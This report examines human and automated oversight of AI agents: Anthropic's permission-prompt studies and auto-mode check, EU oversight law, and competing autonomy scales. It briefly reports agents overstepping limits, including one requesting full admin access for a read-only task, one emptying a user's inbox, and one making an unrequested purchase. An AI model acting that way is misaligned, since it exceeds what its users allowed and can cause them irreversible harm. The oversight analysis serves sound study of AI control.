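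The February study also tried to measure how much damage agents could do. It used 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible.

A Claude model made all these ratings, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They checked the method against internal data and found that the model often recorded human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high. The model also couldn't distinguish real work from tests, or detect a review done after the agent had finished.

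The 0.8% figure is also weak because the model rated each call separately. In the backup task described earlier, the harm came from two calls combined. Rating single calls would miss this, and would also depend on the model's guess about whether another copy of the deleted files existed. Long programming jobs, which involve many small file edits, were overrepresented in the sample relative to their share of agents. File edits are usually easy to undo, so irreversible actions may be more common among agents that send messages or make payments.

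### One dangerous command in each session

Usage records can't show how many dangerous requests people approve, because nobody has labelled which requests are dangerous. Anthropic tried to measure this in a controlled study, published on 7 August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

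Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, since only the text on the screen had changed. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved, and Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of a second model that automatically reviews an agent's actions before they run.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused only six that the check allowed.

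| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the check and the testers had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is less than one percentage point more than the check alone. The testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the check missed, so they did no better where a second opinion was most needed.

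Testers also got worse at refusing dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people who have answered many prompts stop reading them. The early figure may matter more. Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation.

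With over a thousand testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The serious doubts are about how far the result applies outside the study. Anthropic designed the comparison, sells the product that did well in it, and published the result in the same article that announced the new default. The testers also had no stake in the code, and a bad command in the test environment could do little harm. A developer whose company would lose its database might read more carefully than someone paid to finish a session.

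Other features of the study could have biased the result in the other direction. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which often makes people more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous rather than subtly wrong. The decline over a session is less certain than the overall rate. Unless the vendor chose at random when each dangerous command appeared, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have differed from those who had answered five.

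The 89% figure doesn't account for harmless commands that the check blocks by mistake. A check that blocked every command would score 100% and be useless. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company using the check, included a blocked action, and treats this as a sign that the check works without slowing people down. The 10% figure shows that blocks were fairly uncommon, but not how many were justified.

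Other research partly supports the finding that people approve too much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three ways of supervising a simulated day of agent actions: approval of each action, automated review, and rules that users wrote in advance. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the 113 participants' own rules stopped less overreach than either alternative, and a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when they came up.

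*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a sensible choice. One such prompt asked only for permission to run a setup script, which could have done anything. The reports leave out sessions where approval worked, so they can't show how often it fails.

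The invented database agent in the previous section had an expected loss of £100 per step, assuming its developer caught 95% of its wrong commands. If the developer were as inattentive as the average tester, the expected loss would be 0.001 × 0.864 × £2,000,000, or about £1,730 per step. If the automated check replaced the developer, it would be about £220. These catch rates are rough, and the figures for a real company could be very different, but 95% now seems a generous assumption.

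### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve them without reading. The rate alone doesn't show this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if almost all the commands were harmless.

The share of requests that a user refuses depends on three quantities:

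Refusal rate = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

Here *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* is the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that the user refuses, perhaps because the agent has picked the wrong file. Only *c* measures protection. Three hypothetical users who each answer 10,000 prompts can have the same approval rate but very different values of *c*.

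| User | Dangerous requests | Dangerous ones refused | Harmless ones refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a reckless agent | 300 | 300 | 0 | 97% |
| Careful, with a reliable agent | 10 | 10 | 290 | 97% |
| Inattentive, with a reliable agent | 10 | 1 | 299 | 97% |

The controlled study is more informative than the approval rate because it planted requests known to be dangerous and so measured *c* directly.

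Users' settings are also better evidence than the rate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These people may have decided the convenience was worth the risk, but they were no longer reviewing each action.

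Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115 more, and concluded that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue. The practitioners' decisions depended on the scope and risk of an action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. So a developer who approves ten deletions in a scratch folder has revealed little about what they would allow on a live server.

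Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its permission prompts. One reason is probably that a plan contains more to judge than a single command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent products, finds that plans and previews of file edits give people the most information, while the most common prompt is a raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) explains that judging an action may also require information that the action itself doesn't contain. For example, a developer can't tell from a command to delete forty snapshots whether the backups still depend on one of them.

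The 39% shows that people engage with plans, which they have to do before they can catch dangers, but it doesn't prove that they catch more dangers in plans. A user can reject a plan because it is too ambitious or because they want a different design, and may have asked for the plan in order to discuss it. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, since the agent hasn't started work.

A plan lets a person see whether the agent has the wrong goal, but the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study had the most trouble with the implementation, especially when the automation did more than they expected. This suggests that a developer could approve a sensible plan and never see an extra step the agent adds while carrying it out.

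This is an argument for asking at several points and in different ways. A developer could approve the plan, let routine steps run, and review the few steps that would be hard to undo, with their effects shown on screen. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points within a task rather than only at the end. They also recommend that tools distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Someone who refuses to let an agent delete a folder may object only to deleting that folder, or may want the agent to stop deleting things, and a "no" button doesn't record which.

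### A second model in the approver's place

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already set a different default kept it. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, more recent versions start in auto mode for everyone using the agent in a terminal or VS Code. On 22 October, the company announced that most Claude apps on the same plans would follow within a week.

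In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user and allows or blocks them. After a block, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job or asks the user.

The ten-level list has no good place for this arrangement. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, but here the approver is also a computer. Because no person approves the particular action, the closest match is level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the person. An agent with no check at all is also at level 7 if it displays what it has done.

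| Who reviews each action | Level on the short list | Planted commands that would get through |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 5 | 86% |
| A second model | 7 | 11% |
| Nobody | 7 | 100% |

The list therefore gives the same rank to the second and third arrangements, even though they differ greatly in how much they let through. It also ranks the user's approval as less automated than a check that stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands. If the study is a fair guide, a manager who chose the lowest level to be safe would have picked the user's approval and got worse protection.

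A defender of the list could answer that it ranks how much say the person keeps, and the person does have less say in auto mode. This is correct, and the loss matters because approval does more than give someone a chance to catch a mistake. It also lets the person who is responsible decide what happens. A second model may well be better at catching mistakes, such as a £400 refund on a £40 lamp. But whether to give a loyal customer a £40 refund after the deadline is up to the shop's owner, however good the model is at catching mistakes.

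An owner or developer who chooses auto mode still authorises the agent's actions in advance, much as the shop's owner did with the standing rule for refunds under £50. Now that auto mode is the default, though, many users will have authorised it only by not changing a setting, and they may not know that they are no longer the ones reviewing the agent's actions.

A session in auto mode also mixes levels. Most actions are at level 7, but if the agent asks the user after an action is blocked, that request is at level 5. If the agent can't make progress, the software goes back to asking for approval. The user then has to decide the unusual cases after a long stretch with nothing to decide, which is the division of labour Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

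Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This could work better than reviewing everything, since a person who sees two prompts a day may read both. But the testers who had seen few prompts refused only about 17% of dangerous commands, so fewer prompts won't be enough if each one is still a hard-to-interpret line of code.

The company also compared the two arrangements in real use. Among sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Unlike the controlled study, this comparison included people working on their own projects. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work,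 and a model rated both the harm and what the user had asked for. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the percentages don't measure how common such harm is overall.

One case from inside Anthropic resembles the conflicts that Olson and Sarter's pilots missed most often. Someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control over the account. The check blocked the request because it went far beyond what the person had asked for. This is a single example that the company picked, but a tired reviewer could easily approve such a request, since both roles would have given access to the bills.

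Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He was less worried about agents that make mistakes than about people who hide instructions in what an agent reads. An outside firm tested that risk with very good results, but the test was not fully independent because Anthropic paid for it.

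Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This is the same idea as the built-in tool limits that Safin and Balta recommend, and it doesn't depend on a person or machine spotting a bad request. However, an agent that can't reach the live database can't repair it. For work that requires such access, a company still has to decide who or what reviews the agent's actions.

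### When the law treats advice as a decision

A company may also want a person's approval for legal reasons. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can usually ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

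A lender might have an employee click to confirm a computer's recommendation to refuse a loan, then argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because the decision wasn't "solely" automated. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made that argument much harder to defend in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The court ruled that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A narrower reading of the law would have counted only the lender's refusal as a decision. The court reasoned that this would leave a gap in people's protection, because the lender usually doesn't know how the score was calculated, and the company that calculated it could say that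 it had decided nothing.

In the four-stage model, a credit score is information analysis. It doesn't recommend an action, and SCHUFA had no power to grant or refuse the loan. The score would rank well below a machine that acts on the early scales, but the court looked at what happened after the lender received it. A system that ranks as only advisory on the ten-level list can therefore still make a decision in law.

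The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. This is better evidence of reliance on the score than the overall rate at which staff agree with the computer, because it covers only applicants with poor scores. Staff who agree with the computer 97% of the time may be careful and have mostly sound applicants. If they also agree in nearly every case where the computer advises refusal, it is harder to argue that they are deciding for themselves, though they could still be if the advice is usually right.

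The ruling doesn't make all software advice a legal decision. Article 22 concerns personal data and significant effects, so it would rarely cover a £40 refund and has little to do with a coding agent that deletes old backups.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for credit scoring and recruitment, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names.

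The EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where in most cases at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also doesn't specify what share of errors reviewers must catch, so a regulator would have to judge whether a reviewer who refuses one dangerous request in seven provides effective oversight.

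Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority depends on how the organisation treats someone who says no. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that reviewers must be able to object without a penalty, because otherwise nobody will. A loan officer who is formally allowed to reject the computer's advice will seldom do so if she has to explain every disagreement but never an agreement.

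These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in a law that took effect in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

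## What do scales written for AI agents do differently?

Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed at least ten scales for AI agents. Most have five or six levels, and several closely follow SAE's driving levels. But level 3 on one scale rarely matches level 3 on another, because the scales rank different things, such as the user's role, the agent's code, the authority a company gives the agent, or how much of a job the agent does.

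*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) proposed one of the earliest scales for AI agents, in which greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible. Several later scales are meant to separate autonomy from capability.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role. They borrow this focus on the person from Morris and colleagues, but treat autonomy as a choice that the agent's developer makes. In their example, a user asks an agent how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent shares a computer with the user and has the same model and tools at every level, and only the user's role changes.

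| Level and role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and offers code completions | Plans the research and does most of it |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports | Edits the plan, keeps the data analysis, and can take over the agent's work at any point |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks which literature to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
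| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs something, such as a password or agreement on the report's format | Lists in advance the actions that need approval, and answers the agent's requests |
| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report | Reads the activity log, and can press an emergency off-switch |

Levels 3 and 4 differ partly in how the agent asks for input. A level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the final report, while a level 4 agent chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks the user only to confirm it.

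Their distinction between autonomy and agency, which Safin and Balta built on, also applies to this example. The developer can reduce the agent's agency by removing its web browser, or reduce its autonomy by making it ask before each search.

This scale describes long tasks better than the ten-level list does, because it covers who plans the work and who can change it partway through. But it doesn't clearly separate recommending from executing. Level 1 includes both an operator's agent that only suggests a search query and one that carries out a small task when the user asks.

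Approval also appears near both ends of the scale. A level 1 agent needs the user to call on it or approve before it acts, while a level 4 agent needs approval only for consequential actions. This makes it hard to assign a level when a developer lets an agent plan the backup repair but approves every tool call. The agent does the planning, which rules out level 1, but the developer has much more control than a level 4 approver.

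### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, could certify an agent's level. An autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The certifying body would then run its own private tests.

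Other developers could use the certificates when they combine agents. A group of only level 1 agents would get nothing done, because each would wait for an operator. A group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit it.

The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment. In principle, this would have helped Summer Yue, whose agent behaved well on a toy inbox and then emptied much of her real one, but only if somebody had recognised that a bigger inbox was a different environment.

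The proposed test, an assisted evaluation, is less convincing than the certificate. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, a user gives it approvals in the next round, then advice, then closer help, until it passes. The least user involvement needed to pass determines the agent's level.

Suppose an agent completes 88% of the tasks alone, 93% with approvals and 97% with advice.

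| Success rate required | Level assigned |
|---|---|
| 85% | 5 |
| 90% | 4 |
| 95% | 3 |

The same agent gets three different levels depending on how strict the tester is, because the test measures how much help the agent needs to do well. That depends largely on capability, which the scale was supposed to keep separate. The certificate is meant to set an upper limit on what the agent does without its user. A clumsy agent that needs a lot of advice could earn a level 3 certificate even if it sometimes deletes files without asking. To establish an upper limit, the tester would also have to search for such cases or check that the software prevents them.

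### Scoring the code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) assesses an agent's level of autonomy from its orchestration code, the software that routes the model's inputs and outputs. This costs little, and the agent can't damage anything during the assessment because it is never run.

They score five attributes. The first two concern impact, meaning what the system could do, and the other three concern oversight.

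| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Any code the model writes |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container, which keeps the agent from directly changing the machine it runs on | Both the internet and the machine itself |
| Orchestration | Developer fixes the order of the agents' exchanges | Flexible order, with a limit on the number of exchanges | No limit |
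| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

Many of these scores depend on a line or two of code. AutoGen, the agent-building framework in the study, has a human input setting whose values, "always", "terminate" and "never", correspond to the three scores for human involvement.

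Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight applications got the highest autonomy score for actions, and seven got it for both environment and human involvement. None got it for observability, perhaps because open-source developers need logs to fix their own programs.

The researchers also measured how well their ratings agreed, which few designers of autonomy scales have done. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Overall kappa was 0.64, which they call substantial. It was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. The raters agreed least about what an agent could do, partly because developers can add their own tools that don't appear in AutoGen's settings.

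Agreement between raters doesn't show that the scores predict behaviour, and Cihon and colleagues leave the comparison with running agents to later research. Code inspection can find the highest level the software permits, even when a user's instructions hide it, but it can't show how often the model will operate at that level.

Their review of earlier scales shows how loosely people use the word "autonomy". In 2023 LangChain, which makes software for building agents, ranked programs by how much the model decides, from fixed code to a model that chooses its own steps from an unlimited set of actions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, ranked tasks by difficulty, from jobs that take a few minutes to jobs that take a month. A model could complete month-long tasks on METR's scale inside a program that lets it decide very little.

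### Driving levels for agents

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts SAE's levels. An A.0 system can do only what its principal (whoever directs it) dictates. An A.1 system can do a single task, and an A.2 system can do a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take control. An A.3 agent does most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. An A.4 agent does everything in certain circumstances, and an A.5 agent does everything without oversight.

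Scales written for AI agents don't rely on autonomy alone. One framework adds generality, goal complexity and efficacy. Efficacy is how far an agent can perceive and change its environment, and the framework uses a grid to assign it a level from E.0 to E.5.

| Environment | Observation only | Minor effect | Intermediate effect | Comprehensive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
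| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. Recommendations work in much the same way, so the framework treats the step from advice to action as a change in efficacy rather than autonomy. The framework compares a program that recommends trades with one that makes transactions worth millions of dollars.

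The grid has no obvious row for the second program, because it isn't in a simulation, no person carries out its trades, and it doesn't handle physical objects. An agent that deletes a live database has no obvious row either, and neither do most of the actions that matter for software agents.

Outside the observation-only column, moving one column to the right on the grid also raises the rating as much as moving one row down. A minor effect on the physical world therefore gets the same rating as an intermediate effect through people, though the two have no established common unit. Every agent that only observes is rated E.0, even one that reads confidential patient records. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grid as initial guidance and suggest that accounting for speed, scale and reversibility could improve it.

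Goal complexity runs from GC.0, where the agent has no goal, to GC.5, where it generates its own goals without limit. At GC.3, an agent splits a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly. At GC.4, success depends on balancing and sequencing the subgoals. The backup task is GC.4 because the new backups depend on one of the snapshots that the agent deletes, but it looks like GC.3 because repairing the backup and freeing disk space seem like separate subgoals. A developer who knew enough to rate the task correctly would probably have already noticed the danger of deleting that snapshot.

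Two other scales also start from the driving levels. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents that manage, prepare and analyse data by who organises the work, who supervises it and who is responsible for it. At L1 the agent answers questions and people carry out the work. At L2 it can use databases and other tools within a process that people have designed, and at L3 it designs the process under supervision. The line between recommending and executing therefore falls fairly clearly between L1 and L2.

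The top of that scale, however, again depends on capability. An L4 agent finds problems to solve without supervision, while an L5 agent also invents new methods that advance the field. A mediocre agent therefore could not reach L5, however much freedom it had.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) proposed the scale that Shapira and colleagues used to judge their OpenClaw agents. At L3, the agent decides when to hand control back. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if it meets unexpected bleeding.

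L3 is a useful addition for software agents that decide when to ask for help, but it makes an agent's level depend on the agent's judgement. A robot designed for L3 won't call anyone if it fails to recognise bleeding.

This scale also does not clearly separate advice from action at the bottom. Mirsky's example of L1 is a grammar checker that changes nothing unless the writer approves, but she later says that checkers that correct errors without permission are still limited to L1.

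### What a company permits

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the oil company ExxonMobil that has two scales. One is for what an agent can do (C1 to C5), and the other, called the Allowed Autonomy Level, is for what the company lets it do.

| Allowed level | Nickname | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Carry out a small, bounded task when a person calls on it |
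| A2 | Instructions on | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| A3 | Eyes on | Carry out several steps under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse them or another safeguard |
| A4 | Mind on | Pursue a goal within limits set beforehand, without approval for each step, even if some steps are irreversible |
| A5 | Mind off | Run operations under policies that people set beforehand |

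Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets the highest level it is allowed. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they move down one level at a time until it is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

One of the company's agents finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out the cause and runs jobs to fill them. It rates C4 for capability but is allowed to operate only at A3, because a badly run job could corrupt data that other systems use. Another agent answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It could operate at A3, but the company restricts it to A2 because installing equipment of the wrong size down a well is a mistake nobody can undo.

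Separating capability from permission is the most useful change any of the new scales makes. If the company installs a better model, the capability level may rise, but the permission stays the same until somebody decides to change it. In the well example, the consequences of an action are also an explicit reason to choose advice over execution.

The order of the levels is less satisfactory, because an A1 agent may carry out a small task, an A2 agent may only advise, and an A3 agent may act. Someone who thinks of A2 as the safe, advisory level might not expect that an agent at the level below can act. At A3, a person's approval can substitute for reversibility, though people often approve things they should refuse.

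The cap also makes permission depend partly on capability again. A program that only does sums would rate C1, so it could have no more than A1, even if it could safely run all night without supervision. Zheng and colleagues accept elsewhere that a less capable system may warrant more freedom within a narrow scope, which is hard to reconcile with the cap.

They want different reviewers to assign similar systems the same level, but they haven't yet measured whether reviewers do. Both examples come from their own company, and they report no comparison of its errors before and after it adopted the levels.

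*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) accounts for consequences differently. It combines Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels with twelve other dimensions to produce a risk rating. These dimensions, each scored from 1 to 3, include reversibility, system reach and "blast radius", the scale of potential harm. An agent is placed in the high-risk tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or is at autonomy level 5.

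This rule stops a good average from hiding one serious danger, but it also puts very different agents in the same tier. The database agent asks before every command but is high-risk because it can do irreversible damage, while the calculator agent is high-risk because it runs unsupervised, at level 5.

The framework also averages the scores to help separate low from medium risk, but under the rules as written, the average never changes the result. An agent that scores 1 on every dimension is low-risk unless its autonomy level raises the tier. Any agent with a 2 and no 3 is at least medium-risk, whatever its average.

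### Anthropic's research index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. It uses levels from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives these definitions:

- **AL0:** AI has no part in the work.
- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
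- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI finds a problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese press report. The company sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

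The index put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so more than 64% was at AL3, where AI only collaborates on the work. Publishing the full distribution avoids the mistake of assigning one level to a whole company or model. It also shows that most of the work was collaborative, which the widely reported 26% does not.

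The percentage of work that AI leads depends on how one counts the work. Suppose a laboratory has nine tasks that take an hour each and one that takes 91 hours. If AI leads only the nine short tasks, it leads 90% of the tasks but 9% of the hours. Two laboratories' figures can be compared only if both use the same weights. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

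That second risk could bias the index in either direction. In Anthropic's study of tool calls seven months earlier, a Claude model often recorded human involvement where there was none. If the new grader made the same mistake, the index would understate how independently the agents worked. If it overrated Claude's contribution, the index would overstate their independence. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the internal records, though Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor its key metrics.

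The word "supervises" in AL4 is also vague, because it covers both an engineer who reads every change and one who checks only the final result. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked all their actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, but passed only about 50 to people. Individual engineers may have watched their own agents much more closely.

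### The scales side by side

| Scale | What it ranks | Who sets the level | Unit | Do consequences count? | Could an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | The developer | An agent doing a task | Hardly: only in deciding what needs approval | Yes, with a working copy |
| Cihon and colleagues | Settings for impact and oversight | The developer writes the settings, and raters score them | An application | Partly, through actions and environment | Yes, if the code is open |
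| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Whoever assesses the agent | An agent in an environment | Yes, through efficacy | Partly, but much depends on judgement |
| Zhu and colleagues | Who organises, supervises and answers for data work | Whoever classifies the agent | A data agent | No | Partly, from published descriptions |
| Mirsky | Independence from a human teammate | The designer | An agent | No | Partly, by watching when it hands over |
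| Zheng and colleagues | Permission, with capability separate | The organisation | A whole system in one deployment | Yes | Only with access to the company's review |
| Liu and colleagues | Risk, with autonomy as one input | The organisation's assessor | An agent, or a group of agents | Yes | Only with access to details of the deployment |
| Anthropic's index | AI's part in research work | A Claude model | A category of research tasks | No | Not without internal records |

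The backup task shows how these differences affect a rating. Suppose the developer approves only the plan.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the planning fits level 3 because the developer can request changes to the plan before work starts, whereas a level 4 agent displays its plan without seeking feedback. The rest of the task is closer to level 4, because a level 3 agent would also consult the developer during the work and this one doesn't. However, a level 4 agent should seek approval for a consequential action such as the deletion.

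The developer has in effect permitted A4 on the Allowed Autonomy scale. The agent pursues a goal within limits the developer approved at the start, and one of its actions is irreversible.

If the agent puts the snapshots in the 30-day holding folder instead of deleting them, and the developer also watches the work, the permission could fall to A3, because somebody could restore the snapshots. The level on Feng and colleagues' scale stays the same, since the developer still reviews the plan and still has no say in which snapshots the agent picks. Making an action reversible can change the agent's autonomy rating on only one of the two scales, because only that scale depends on what happens if the agent is wrong.

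### The single number and the missing unit

The new scales fix several faults in the ten-level list. They cover planning as well as approval, most can describe an agent that works through a long task, and some consider what it can damage. The scales from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel and from Cihon and colleagues also keep their dimensions separate, so a reader can see, for example, that an agent has great freedom but few tools.

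Labelling a product still means giving it a single number. Feng and colleagues assign Microsoft Copilot to level 1, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator to level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research to level 3 and the coding agent Devin to level 4, based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025. Operator bought a journalist a dozen eggs when he had asked it only to find some. Level 2 fits Operator's design, which lets a user take over at any point, better than it fits this purchase, because the journalist didn't know the agent was about to pay.

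Choosing which unit to score is a harder problem, and inspecting the code doesn't solve it. Two of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues scored, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each had one sub-agent that involved a person and others that did the work without human involvement. Yet Dream Team got the highest autonomy score for human involvement and GraphRAG the lowest. There may have been good reasons for this in the code, but a rater who looked at the sub-agent that talks to the user could easily reach a different score from one who looked at the sub-agents doing the work.

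Zheng and colleagues sensibly rate a multi-agent system as a whole, because agents can do more together than any of them can alone. Each sub-agent in the drilling-data system rates C3, while the system that coordinates them rates C4. But a single rating doesn't distinguish between the system's actions. The system could read a log without approval and need approval before it repairs anything, and its A3 rating would cover both.

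Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's lowest levels depend on how tasks are counted, because A.1 means one automated task and A.2 means several. Repairing a backup could count as one task or nine. Sheridan and Verplank's scale did state its unit, a single decision step. Among the newer scales, Anthropic's index comes closest to naming its units, with 378 detailed categories of work, but one category may include both fixing a typo and deleting the only copy of a dataset.
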